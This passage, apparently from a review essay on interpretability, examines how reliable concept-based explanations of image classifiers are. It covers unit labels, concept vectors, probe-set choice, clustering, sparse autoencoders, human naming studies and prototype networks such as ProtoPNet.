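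*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) shows this in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. When an invertible map was applied to the network's internal layer and the final classifier was adjusted to compensate, the network gave the same answer for every test image, but the cosine similarities between images changed substantially.

Divergence alone therefore can't show that a label is wrong. How far this argument applies to real models depends on how much of their divergence is linear. The linear corrections in the previous section suggest that much of it is, but not all.

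Agreement about similarity doesn't guarantee that a unit will match a label. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of an AlexNet layer. A rotation leaves every distance unchanged, and the rest of the network can undo it, so the similarity structure stays the same and the network's answers can too. But after the rotation, the number of different concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. Multiplying each unit's values by its own positive factor changes the distances but not the labels, because the highest 0.5% of each unit's values stay in the same places.

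| Change to the internal numbers | Distances | Labels of single units | Linear readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | unchanged | mostly lost | unchanged |
| Stretching each unit separately | changed | unchanged | unchanged |
| Invertible linear map in general | changed | usually lost | unchanged |

In Bau and colleagues' experiment, the concepts were still in the network after the rotation, but they were spread over many units. A unit's label therefore describes the particular numbers the network calculates with, and similarity scores can't confirm or refute it.

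### Readable information and the direction of a concept

A readout shows only that the information is present. Koh and colleagues call accurate linear readout necessary but not sufficient for interpreting a trained model, because it doesn't show how to change the model's internal numbers so that only the concept changes. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* makes a similar objection to network dissection, which doesn't test whether removing a unit would affect how the network handles the concept.

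Concept activation vectors are meant to supply this missing test, but the linear-map argument doesn't protect them completely. Kim and colleagues find a vector w that reads the concept from an embedding, then use it as a direction in which to move the embedding. Suppose that in one model w = (1, −1) and the zebra vector is g = (2, 1). A step along w changes the zebra score by w · g = 2 − 1 = 1, so the concept appears to favour "zebra". If we double the first number in every embedding, halve the second, and adjust the two vectors to match, they become w′ = (½, −2) and g′ = (1, 2). The model still gives the same answers, and the readout still sorts every picture the same way. But w′ · g′ = ½ − 4 = −3.5, so the concept now appears to count against "zebra".

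The problem does not arise if the direction d is the average embedding of the striped pictures minus the average of the others. After the map, d becomes Md, and its product with the category vector stays the same. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports a related problem in practice. Linear separators predicted well whether a concept was present but poorly estimated the direction in which it varied, and this affected the measured sensitivity. The paper proposes a type of concept vector that leaves out distracting signals. The difference between averages also has a weakness, because it includes everything else that distinguishes the two groups of pictures.

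### Changing the probe set

Ramaswamy and colleagues measured in 2022 how much explanations depend on the choice of pictures. With each of several methods, they explained the same scene classifier twice, using two collections of labelled photographs, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal. Because the classifier didn't change, any difference between the two explanations came from the choice of collection.

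The simplest method finds the concepts whose presence in a picture best predicts the classifier's answer. With ADE20k, the concepts for ice-hockey arenas were "grandstand", "goal", "ice-rink" and "scoreboard", while with Pascal they were "plaything" and "road". For cornfields, they were "field", "plant", "sky" and "streetlight" with ADE20k, but "tire", "sky", "dog", "water" and "signboard" with Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues also compared the labels that network dissection gave to 123 units with the two datasets, and 60 units got very different ones. One unit's label changed from "tent" to "bus", and another's from "washer" to "bicycle". Some of the other changes were harmless, such as "plant" becoming "potted-plant".

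Concept activation vectors also changed. For 32 concepts that were fairly easy to recognise in both collections, the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of less than 0.1, so they were almost perpendicular. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the contents of the collections are responsible. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures but only 0.5% of the ADE20k pictures.

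The low cosine similarity is weaker evidence than the changed labels. Cosine similarity depends on the coordinates, as the digit experiment shows, and in a space with hundreds of dimensions, two almost perpendicular directions can both sort the same pictures well. Applying the direction learned from one collection to pictures from the other would test the match more directly. Even if both directions sort well, the result is worrying for anyone using them, because a step along one may raise a category's score while a step along the other lowers it.

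Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe set that resembles the model's training data. The label is then more likely to hold for the pictures the model usually handles, though this offers little assurance about unusual ones. They also found that the concepts in explanations were often harder to learn than the categories they were supposed to explain. For example, "toilet", "shower" and "bathtub" were all harder to learn than "bathroom". This makes it doubtful that the model recognises the bathtub first and infers the bathroom from it, which is what a reader of the explanation would naturally assume.

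Participants in the same study didn't gain much from the explanations. Those given explanations with eight concepts predicted the model's output correctly 65% of the time on average, compared with 60% for those who saw example images instead, and results varied widely from person to person. With 32 concepts, participants also found it harder to say which concepts were present in a picture. Even a label that matches well may therefore do little to help people predict the model's output.

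### Changing the annotation

ADE20k and Pascal differ in both their photographs and their labels, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, come closer to isolating the effect of the labels. They kept the ADE20k photographs and vocabulary, but replaced the regions people had outlined with regions drawn by a segmentation model, which assigns a word to every pixel. Their method extends network dissection by allowing explanations that combine words, as in "cat or dog, and brown". It also divides each unit's activity into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and explains each one separately.

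The two sets of explanations shared 86%, 91%, 82%, 70% and 56% of their labels, from the weakest range of unit activity to the strongest. The drop in the strongest range matters because network dissection bases its labels on a unit's strongest activity. One unit was labeled "cdplayer" using the human annotation and "videoplayer" using the model's, although both labels probably refer to the same kind of device. La Rosa and Gilpin attribute differences in 12% of the concepts to granularity, or how finely an annotation divides things up. In a third of these cases, a more general word from a dictionary-like database covered both labels. The rest involved labels that nearly always appeared together in the relevant pictures, such as "mountain" and "hill".

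Some of these disagreements would mislead a reader more than others, but a count of changed labels treats them all alike. A reader who is told "CD player" instead of "video player" will make nearly the same predictions about new pictures. The segmentation model also made plain errors, such as labelling upright tanks as arcade machines, which would mislead any reader.

Labels can be irrelevant when the pictures used to choose them have little to do with the model's task. When La Rosa and Gilpin probed a bird classifier with ADE20k, one of the best-matching labels was "pool table", with an overlap of 0.328, about eight times the threshold that Bau and colleagues used. The unit with that label may well have been active on pool tables in those photographs, but that explains very little about how the model identifies birds. On a scale from 1 to 5, a hundred participants rated the relevance of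 such labels at 1.5 on average, compared with 4.3 for labels based on bird photographs and a vocabulary suited to birds.

### Several concepts for the same examples

A larger and better-chosen probe set reduces these problems, but any finite set of examples fits more than one concept. W. V. O. Quine illustrated this difficulty in 1960 with a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean the rabbit, its ears or the position it is sitting in. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) compares an image classifier in training to this linguist. If every photograph labelled "wolf" contains snow, the training examples don't rule out that the word refers to the snow.

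With concept-based explanations, the researcher is in the linguist's position, trying to work out from a limited number of cases what a unit or direction responds to. Räz, who gave the example of the aeroplane and the shiny tube, calls such a set of cases a *partial extension* of a concept. For example, when Kim and colleagues used their "CEO" direction to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes, so the direction may have had more to do with business suits than with running a company.

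Demichelis concludes that there is no hope of a complete explanation, because no rule fixes how a person or a machine applies a word. But people also learn "striped" from a limited number of examples, and they use it in much the same way, plausibly because they find the same things similar. A model that judges similarity differently may not apply the word to new cases as they do.

For example, suppose the probe set contains only mug B, labelled "plain", and mug C, labelled "striped". B is also the only mug on a green background, so the labels fit the background as well as they fit the stripes. Many lines separate the two pictures, and a common rule is to choose the one halfway between them, which leaves the most room on both sides. By people's distances, A is nearer to B, so the line classifies it as plain. But by the model's distances, A is nearer to C, so the line classifies it as striped,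 although it has no stripes.

The linear-map argument shows that a correct separator exists in both spaces, but training may not find it. When several separators fit the examples, as is usual with real embeddings, distances influence which one training picks. If an embedding has a thousand numbers and the probe set has 60 pictures, some flat boundary will almost always separate any 30 of them from the other 30, whatever they show. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) describes a parallel problem for similarity measures, where a measure that is unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same result for any embeddings with at least as many dimensions as there are images. Perfect separation of a small probe set is therefore no evidence that a direction represents the concept unless the direction also correctly sorts pictures that weren't used to find it.

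In the example, adding A to the probe set with the label "plain" rules out the background reading. A researcher who suspects a particular confusion can always look for such a picture. It is harder to catch a confusion that nobody has thought of or that the vocabulary has no word for. Räz applies the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's argument that the best hypothesis on a list may still be false, because the true one may not be on the list. La Rosa and Gilpin found such a case in a unit that seemed to respond to shops or shop windows. ADE20k has no label for either, so the method's explanation was "trade name". When they added the missing words, the new explanation included them and overlapped better with the unit's activity.

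That repair depended on someone looking at the pictures and noticing what was missing. Other methods first find patterns in the model, by clustering or with sparse features, and name them afterwards. They don't need a fixed list of labels, but someone still has to choose the names. Räz suggests two other remedies. Researchers can look for the same concept with several methods that have different weaknesses, since agreement between them is unlikely to be an accident. They can also build artificial datasets that control parts and textures as well as categories. Such a dataset could pair every pattern with every background, including a striped mug on green, so that neither would predict the other.

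## Naming patterns found inside the model

Some methods first find patterns inside the model, usually with clustering, matrix factorisation or sparse autoencoders, and someone then names the patterns from example images. All three techniques rely on distances in the model's representation space, so the patterns they find depend partly on which images the model treats as similar.

### Clustering pieces of images

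Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), the method that Ghorbani and colleagues introduced, explains one category at a time. To explain "police van", it takes 50 photographs of police vans and cuts each one up three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, so that the pool contains textures, parts and whole objects. It resizes every piece to the classifier's input size and records its embedding z_i in one of the later layers. It then sorts the pieces into 25 clusters by looking for the assignment that minimises

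Σ |z_i − m_c(i)|²,

where m_c(i) is the average embedding of the cluster that contains piece i. ACE keeps the 40 pieces nearest to each average and drops clusters that come from only a few photographs. Finally, it uses concept activation vectors to measure how much each remaining cluster matters to the category.

Clustering can find concepts that nobody would have listed in advance. For "basketball", the most important cluster showed players' jerseys rather than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 of the training photographs and found a jersey in 48 of them.

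Here the network's distances, rather than a person's eye, determine which pieces are grouped as similar. Ghorbani and colleagues justify this with earlier work in which distances in the later layers of such networks measured perceived similarity well. The odd-one-out results cast doubt on this, and the linear-map argument doesn't help, because stretching a space preserves linear readouts but can change the clusters. With the three mugs from the previous section, people's distances would group the two plain mugs, but the model's would group the two on white. Someone asked to name the model's cluster sees a plain mug and a striped one and may answer "mug", which also fits the mug on green. "White background" is a better name, but the person may not think of it without seeing what the cluster leaves out.

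Thirty people tested ACE's clusters. When shown five image pieces from one cluster and one from elsewhere, they picked the odd one out 99% of the time, compared with 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. When they were asked to describe a cluster in one word, an average of 56% gave the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

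People could therefore usually see what the pieces had in common. But ACE keeps only the pieces nearest the centre of each cluster, all from photographs of one category, so the participants didn't see the borderline cases, where their word for a cluster was least likely to match the model's grouping. Ghorbani and colleagues report a few incoherent clusters, and suggest that the network may treat things as similar that people don't. None of the incoherent clusters was among the five most important for any of the 100 categories they examined.

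### Factorisation and sparse autoencoders

Clustering assigns each piece to a single pattern, even if it shows both fur and grass. Matrix factorisation allows mixtures. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, describe one such method, CRAFT, and propose a change to it. CRAFT cuts photographs of one category into patches, stacks the patches' embeddings into a table A, and looks for two smaller tables U and W that minimise

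½ |A − UWᵀ|².

Each column of W is a pattern, and each row of U lists how much of every pattern a patch contains. No entry can be negative, so patterns cannot cancel each other out. Researchers usually extract 25 patterns per category. CRAFT then ranks them by how much of the variation in the model's output each accounts for.

The squared error weights deviations equally in every direction, whether or not the classifier uses that direction. Suppose a patch has the embedding (10, 1) and the zebra vector is (0, 5), so the zebra score is 5. The approximation (10, 0) has a squared error of 1 but reduces the score to 0. The approximation (8, 1) has a squared error of 4 but leaves the score at 5. Because factorisation minimises squared error, it selects the first approximation, even though only the second preserves the zebra score.

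FACE, the method that Bhusal and colleagues propose, therefore adds a penalty for changing the model's answer:

½ |A − UWᵀ|² + λ Σ p_y log(p_y / q_y),

where p_y is the probability that the model gives category y from the original embedding, q_y is the probability it gives from the approximation, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities agree. Bhusal and colleagues started with photographs that a classifier had labelled correctly and replaced the embeddings with approximations. With CRAFT's approximations, the classifier recognised only 40% of the trains. With FACE's, it got every photograph right in all the categories shown.

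FACE sometimes improved the probabilities only slightly. For the same type of classifier on ImageNet, the average divergence was 0.240 with CRAFT and 0.220 with FACE. For a face classifier with four categories, it fell much further, from 0.110 to 0.021. A standard inequality limits the total difference between two sets of probabilities to the square root of twice the divergence. For FACE on ImageNet, this limit is 0.66 out of a possible 2, so the guarantee is loose.

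A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of patterns, usually called features, for all categories at once, but lets only a few be active in any one place. It turns an embedding a into a long list of feature activities z_k, sets all but the largest to zero, and rebuilds the embedding as

â = b + Σ z_k d_k,

where d_k is the direction of feature k and b is a constant. Training minimises |a − â|². If a model spreads images widely according to their backgrounds, errors about backgrounds are costly, and training will tend to devote more features to them.

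Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, trained such autoencoders on six vision models. Each autoencoder had ten times as many features as the model's embedding has numbers, with 38 active per image patch. The features depended partly on the random starting point. When they trained a second autoencoder for each model, 84% of the original features had a reasonably close counterpart in the second one for DINOv2, but only about half did for CLIP and DINOv3. If a feature doesn't reappear, its name may describe one run of the method more than the model.

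### Whether people can locate and describe features

Earlier studies showed people pictures that activated a unit strongly or weakly, then asked which of two new pictures would activate it strongly. Colin and colleagues found this test flawed because people could apparently reject the wrong picture without understanding the unit. When the researchers replaced the strongly activating pictures with moderately activating ones that revealed almost nothing about the unit, people still chose correctly 60% of the time for one network and 54% for another.

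Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tests that offered no answers to choose from. They took one photograph for each of 559 broad groups of ImageNet categories and selected the three features that contributed most to each model's classification of each photograph. For each feature, participants saw a computer-generated image that activated it, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heat maps showing where it was activated.

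In the first test, which measures *localizability*, participants clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph. If p is the share of pixels with a lower heat value than the clicked one, and m is the share below the average heat value, the score is

0.5 p/m if p is below m, and 0.5 + 0.5 (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise.

If 60% of pixels are below the average, a click on a pixel hotter than 90% of the others scores 0.875. An average pixel scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. But a random click scores 0.75 − m/2 on average, where m is the fraction of pixels below the average. This is below 0.5 when a feature's heat is concentrated in a small area, which puts such features at a slight disadvantage.

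In the second test, which measures *semanticity*, participants described the feature in a short phrase and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Plausibility is the similarity between a description and crops of the nine photographs, measured with a version of CLIP. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, measured with a language model. Colin and colleagues recruited about 440 people online and analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed their checks.

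| Model | Trained on | Localizability (%) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | category labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | category labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
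| SigLIP | images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The last four are foundation models, which developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. All four scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on localizability, plausibility and agreement. The differences in plausibility look small because the scores could only range from about 0.13 to 0.35. Mismatched descriptions averaged 0.19. Classification accuracy didn't predict any of the three scores.

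The finding that foundation models have lower localizability than supervised models depends heavily on one supervised model, ViT-B. The smaller supervised model, ViT-S, scored about the same as CLIP and DINOv3. When Colin and colleagues rescored the clicks with a different kind of heat map, ViT-S scored below both CLIP and DINOv3, and ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank to about one point. The supervised and foundation models differ more clearly in the descriptions. Using ImageNet photographs and categories throughout may also have favoured models trained on category labels.

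Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, even though that model had the lowest localizability and agreement. A researcher who names features without testing the names on new pictures or comparing them with those other people chose could easily be overconfident too.

### What a correlation over six models can support

Colin and colleagues also compared these scores with how closely each model matched human similarity judgements, both coarse and fine. Coarse judgements, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, compare broad kinds. They came mainly from the odd-one-out data on 1,854 kinds of object. Fine judgements concern small differences, such as those between two species of butterfly. Agreement with the coarse judgements correlated with localizability at 0.84 and with both measures of description at 0.85. Agreement with the fine judgements did not correlate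 significantly with any of the three scores.

This fits the account of clustering above. If a model groups things that people see as the same broad kind, the pictures that activate a feature are more likely to share something people can name. But six models are too few to establish the connection. The usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.84 over six cases runs from about 0.1 to 0.98. That calculation also assumes the cases are independent, but DINOv2 and DINOv3 come from the same line of work. Colin and colleagues also calculated more than two dozen correlations, some of which could be significant by chance. With a second set of coarse judgements, the correlations were 0.71 for localizability and 0.6 for the descriptions, and none was significant.

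The correlation between coarse agreement and localizability also depends on the type of correlation used. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (2026), an abstract by Colin, Oliver and Serre, lists the agreement scores for each model, which give an ordinary correlation of about 0.83. The full paper describes its 0.84 as a rank correlation, but the ranks give only about 0.77, which would arise by chance roughly one time in ten. CLIP matched people's coarse choices 50.7% of the time and DINOv3 43.3%, yet their localizability was almost identical.

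The result for fine judgements is also weak evidence, because all six models scored between 83.5% and 87.8% on them, which leaves little variation to predict anything from.

The concentration of a feature's activity in one part of the picture also correlated with localizability, at 0.91, and with plausibility, at 0.99. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that concentration and coarse agreement may vary together, and six models are too few to separate them. The study therefore provides a plausible hypothesis, which researchers could test by changing one model's coarse similarity structure and repeating the two tests.

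### Whether the patterns account for the output

People may understand a set of patterns that explains little of what the model does. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026), test this by calculating the model's scores from the explanation alone. For each category y they take

ŝ_y = Σ α_yk c_yk,

where c_yk is the amount of pattern k in the image and α_yk is its stated importance for the category. They keep the calculation this simple because a reader would have to do something like it mentally to get from the explanation to the answer. They then convert the scores into probabilities p̂_y and measure

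E = ½ Σ |p_y − p̂_y|,

which is the share of probability that the explanation puts on the wrong categories.

They checked the measure, E, on explanations whose relative quality they knew. E was 0 when the explanation was the classifier's own final weights. It rose to 0.862 when only the importances were randomized, and to 0.883 when the directions were randomized too. An older measure, which rebuilds the embedding from the patterns and passes it through the model, gave a perfect score to the explanation with only the importances randomized, because it doesn't use the importances.

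Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods on the final layer of an object classifier, with five patterns per category. Sparse autoencoders did best, with an error of 0.195. CRAFT's error was 0.878, almost the same as for a random explanation. It still ranked the right category first for 91% of images, so an explanation can identify the top category even when it is badly wrong about everything else.

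This test puts CRAFT at a disadvantage because CRAFT finds patterns for a category using only photographs of that category. Kumar and Ahuja applied the patterns to photographs of every category, which they give as one reason for the errors. CRAFT's importances are also shares of variation, not weights for a sum, so the calculated scores may be on the wrong scale. Someone who only wants to know which parts of a train matter for the label "train" may not need the other probabilities, but the result still counts against any claim that the explanation reproduces the model's computation.

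FACE wasn't among the seven methods, but the criticism applies to its most striking example. Bhusal and colleagues trained a classifier to sort portraits into black hair, blond hair, grey hair and wearing a hat. For "grey hair", CRAFT's top pattern was hair, and the top pattern from another method, ICE, was the forehead. FACE's was facial features, and Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the model actually relies on these.

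The evidence that FACE is right comes partly from deletion tests, which set the most important patterns to zero and measure how far accuracy drops. Kumar and Ahuja object that a zero may not mean the concept is absent, and that the altered embedding may be unlike any the classifier normally receives. FACE's advantage over CRAFT on these portraits was also small, with a deletion score of 0.635 against 0.604, and CRAFT's score varied by about as much between runs. FACE's close match to the model's probabilities is better evidence that its 25 patterns together retain the information needed for classification. But it doesn't show which pattern matters most, because that comparison doesn't use the patterns' importance scores.

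Even if FACE has found the right pattern, "facial features" is too broad a name for it. People with black hair have facial features too, so the pattern must be more specific, such as wrinkles. A reader can't use the explanation to predict how the model will label a young person with dyed grey hair. Changing only the hair colour in a portrait, and then only the face, would test both the pattern and its name.

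### Different names for the same pattern

Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, studied how people name such patterns. They attached a small network to a bird classifier so that five features per species reproduced the classifier's scores. For each photograph, they kept the smallest set of features that accounted for at least 90% of the evidence for the species and made a heat map of each one. Five people then grouped the maps for 12 species and named the groups.

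For most species, they left roughly 20% to 40% of the maps unnamed, and mostly agreed on which ones. Some of these maps highlighted the edge of the picture or a patch of background. Others made sense but were too rare to form a group.

The annotators grouped the maps more consistently than they named them. When Hamidi-Haines and colleagues paired each of one person's groups with at most one of another's, 78% of the maps that both had named fell into matching groups. Allowing one group to correspond to several raised this to 91%. The researchers warn that the exact words are not consistent across annotators. For example, one person's "eye" could correspond to another's "head", "eye" and "head and wing". A reader told that the model looks at the eye would expect it to fail when the eye is hidden, but might not expect this if told that it looks at the head.

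A single feature also often needed several names. On average, only about half of a feature's named maps belonged to the group the annotator used most often for it, so one name per feature would have misdescribed many of the cases in which it was active.

People may not notice when a concept is wrong. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, showed 33 people photographs of railway scenes, each with a verdict of "dangerous" or "not dangerous" from a simulated AI system. Five snippets from other photographs supposedly showed what the system had seen. If the photograph showed a person walking on the tracks, the snippets for a precise concept showed people walking on tracks, those for a more general concept showed people doing various things on tracks, and those for a wrong concept showed only people standing on tracks.

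Participants rated the system's performance at 62.8 out of 100 on average when the concepts were precise, 54.8 when they were too general and 56.6 when they showed the wrong action. The last two ratings did not differ significantly, although the general concepts suggest that the system would react to anyone on the tracks and the wrong ones suggest that it might miss people who are walking. Participants did notice errors about what mattered most, as the rating fell to 39.9 when the snippets varied in where people were relative to the tracks.

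The participants may have noticed the difference in actions but thought it unimportant, since the danger came from being on the tracks. Müller didn't test concepts that were consistently wrong about position, so the study doesn't show whether people would confuse a general concept with one that is wrong about the most important feature. The concepts were also made by hand, and participants rated the system rather than predicting its answers. Still, high ratings for a concept are poor evidence that readers have understood how general it is.

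### Nameable patterns and used patterns

How easily people can name a pattern doesn't show how much the model uses it. Asphalt appears in almost every photograph of a police van and forms an easily named cluster, but ACE scored it as unimportant to the classifier's answer. A researcher who named the clusters without measuring their importance would have included asphalt in the explanation.

The reverse case is harder to detect. In the bird study, the maps that annotators left unnamed all belonged to features that contributed substantially to the score, though some of those maps may have been unclear because of how the researchers drew them. In Kumar and Ahuja's comparison, two of the more faithful methods describe each concept by a group of directions and include a remainder that no one can interpret and the explanation can't show. Colin and colleagues' autoencoders left 10% to 29% of the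 variation in the embeddings unexplained, and part of that may also affect the output.

ACE's results are more encouraging, since its most important clusters were all coherent. But ACE can find only patterns that occupy a connected piece of an image, and Ghorbani and colleagues accept that it may miss more abstract ones. An explanation that lists only the patterns with good names will therefore tend to look more complete than it is. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues dealt with this by putting "other" in the explanation wherever a feature had contributed to the answer but nobody could name it.

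## Explaining a decision by its resemblance to examples

An explanation can show the reader an example of a pattern instead of naming it. A system might explain that it identified a bird as a woodpecker because the bird's head looks like the one in another photograph. The reader still has to see the resemblance.

### How a prototype network classifies an image

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built this form of explanation into ProtoPNet, an image classifier they trained to tell 200 bird species apart. An ordinary network first turns the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of embeddings, one for each patch of the image. The model also stores ten *prototypes* per species. Each prototype is a list of numbers the same length as a patch embedding.

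For each of the 2,000 prototypes, the model finds the patch with the closest embedding. If d is the distance between the two, the similarity score is

s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The score rises as the distance shrinks. A squared distance of 1 gives a score of about 0.7, 0.1 gives 2.4, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The model multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results to get a total for each species. In one example, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 against a stored head of that species, and its wing scored 4.392 against a stored wing.

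Training has three stages. The first adjusts the network and the prototypes together. It penalises wrong answers, pulls at least one patch of every training photograph towards a prototype of the right species, and pushes patches away from the prototypes of other species. The second stage replaces each prototype with the embedding of the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so the picture a reader sees is the patch whose embedding the model uses in its comparisons. The third stage adjusts the weights so that the answer depends as little as possible on the prototypes of other species. ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same networks without prototypes, and it was more accurate with two of the six networks.

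### Why the explanation needs a shared sense of similarity

ProtoPNet's answer depends only on its similarity scores, so, like a concept bottleneck model, it largely meets the use condition by design. But because distances in the embedding space determine that answer, ProtoPNet lacks the protection that a linear readout has when the space is stretched.

For example, suppose a patch lies at (1, 0), a prototype of species A at (0, 0) and a prototype of species B at (1, 2). The squared distances are 1 and 4, so A gets the higher score. If we triple the first number in every embedding, the squared distances become 9 and 4, and B gets the higher score.

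The explanation "this looks like that" accurately describes the model's calculation if "looks like" means "is close in the embedding space". Readers don't know that space, so they take the phrase in its human sense, and in that sense the explanation is false if people don't find the two patches alike. Unlike "striped", "looks like" doesn't specify how the patches are similar, so readers who don't see the resemblance have nothing else to go on.

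Chen and colleagues infer from a high score that the patch and the prototype show similar concepts. The training doesn't require this, because it rewards closeness between patches that help identify a species, whether or not they look alike. But Chen and colleagues report that the patches nearest to a prototype generally show the same thing, such as the head of a black-footed albatross. The exceptions were usually patches of background, which they could remove.

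People and models can also disagree about similarity in general but agree about the closest matches, which are the only ones the explanation shows. Researchers therefore can't tell from a low odd-one-out score whether prototype explanations mislead readers, and have to test the matches directly.

### Changing images in ways that people barely notice

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argued that ProtoPNet is interpretable only if the model scores two patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person. They tested both directions of this condition on the bird photographs.

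In the first experiment, the researchers started with a correctly classified photograph of a bird. If a head prototype matched the bird's head, for instance, they calculated faint noise that would move the match to another part of the picture, such as the stomach. The noise changed no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 255, and the model still named the right species. The researchers tried to move the matches of the five highest-scoring prototypes in each of 200 photographs, and counted a success if at least one moved. The success rate was 99.5% for one network and 93% for another.

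These rates would be lower if all five prototypes had to move. The noise was also designed to make the model err, and most image classifiers are vulnerable to such noise, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary photographs produce absurd matches. It does show that a very high similarity score can occur without any visible resemblance.

The second experiment used a more realistic disturbance. Hoffmann and colleagues picked half of the species at random and saved their training photographs as heavily compressed JPEG files, which leaves faint marks in the image. This might happen by accident if a dataset combined photographs from different sources. When they gave the model uncompressed versions of test photographs from these species, the scores of the top prototypes fell sharply, although the pictures looked almost the same as the compressed versions.

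| Network inside ProtoPNet | Accuracy with compression as in training | Accuracy with no compression |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The photographs of the other species were identical in both tests, so the entire drop in accuracy came from the compressed half. If the two halves contain about the same number of test photographs, accuracy on that half fell by roughly 63 to 72 percentage points. The models had evidently learned to recognise these species largely by the compression marks.

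Any classifier might learn such a shortcut, but here the explanation hides it. A reader sees one bird's head matched with another's, finds the match convincing, and predicts that the model will also recognise a clean copy of the photograph. The two patches look alike to people, but the model's score depends on something else they share. So it is not enough for transfer that people and the model agree on which patches are similar, if they base that similarity on different features.

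Hoffmann and colleagues also tried to make the models more robust. Training on deliberately disturbed images cut the success rate of the first experiment to 34% and 27%, but accuracy on normal photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% for one network and from 79.6% to 58.8% for the other. Compressing a random half of all training images, regardless of species, made the scores less erratic and kept accuracy on uncompressed photographs within two percentage points of the models trained without compression. However, the compression method requires knowing about the disturbance in advance.

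### Asking people about the matches

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) studied ordinary photographs of birds. In each of their studies, 50 people recruited online rated how similar image regions were to the prototypes the model had matched them with. For ProtoTree, a related model that compares an image with one prototype after another along the branches of a decision tree, the correlation between people's ratings and the model's scores was 0.06. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52 in two versions of the study, and neither was statistically significant.

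The ProtoPNet figures are weak evidence. Correlations of that size, with reported p-values of 0.49 and 0.12, imply only about ten data points each, so the true values could be quite different. The ProtoTree figure may also overstate the disagreement. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example from this study in which all the model's scores lie between 0.960 and 0.993. If most scores were that close together, they would correlate weakly with almost any set of ratings.

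Other results from the same project are more relevant to transfer. Participants who saw ProtoPNet's explanations accepted 73% of its correct answers but also 54% of its wrong ones. In another test, participants saw explanations for four species, without the names, and had to pick the right one. They succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. This test used only photographs that the models had classified correctly.

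Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, objected that people may interpret a rating scale differently from one another, and that the rectangles in the earlier study could cover much more than the region the model had matched. They outlined the matched regions more precisely and replaced ratings with choices. Participants saw two pairs, each with a prototype and the region it matched in a new photograph, and could accept one pair, both or neither as similar. In a separate task, they made the same kind of choice about whether prototypes on their own showed an identifying part of the subject. The photographs showed birds, cars, cats and dogs.

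| Method | Prototypes accepted on their own | Matches accepted as similar |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% |

All but ACE are prototype networks. For ACE, the second column shows how often people accepted two pieces from the same cluster as similar.

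People accepted fewer than half of the matches for every method, even though the matches came from the prototypes that mattered most to each answer. The format may have lowered these figures, because the instructions also told participants to select the closer of the two pairs, and some may have passed over an acceptable pair. ACE's low figure supports this, since people had picked out the odd piece almost perfectly in the earlier test of its clusters. But participants accepted 90% of ProtoTree's prototypes in the first task, which had nearly the same format. They could see what the prototypes showed but usually didn't see the same thing in the matched regions.

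Participants nevertheless predicted ProtoPNet's answer correctly 96% of the time from its ten highest-scoring matches. Each match came with a species number and a confidence level, so they could have counted how often each number appeared without looking at the pictures. Davoodi and colleagues also excluded photographs where ten matches were not enough to reproduce the model's answer. For ProtoPool, ten were enough for only 12% of the bird photographs, so an explanation short enough to read would usually omit something the answer depended on.

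### Whether later prototype networks close the gap

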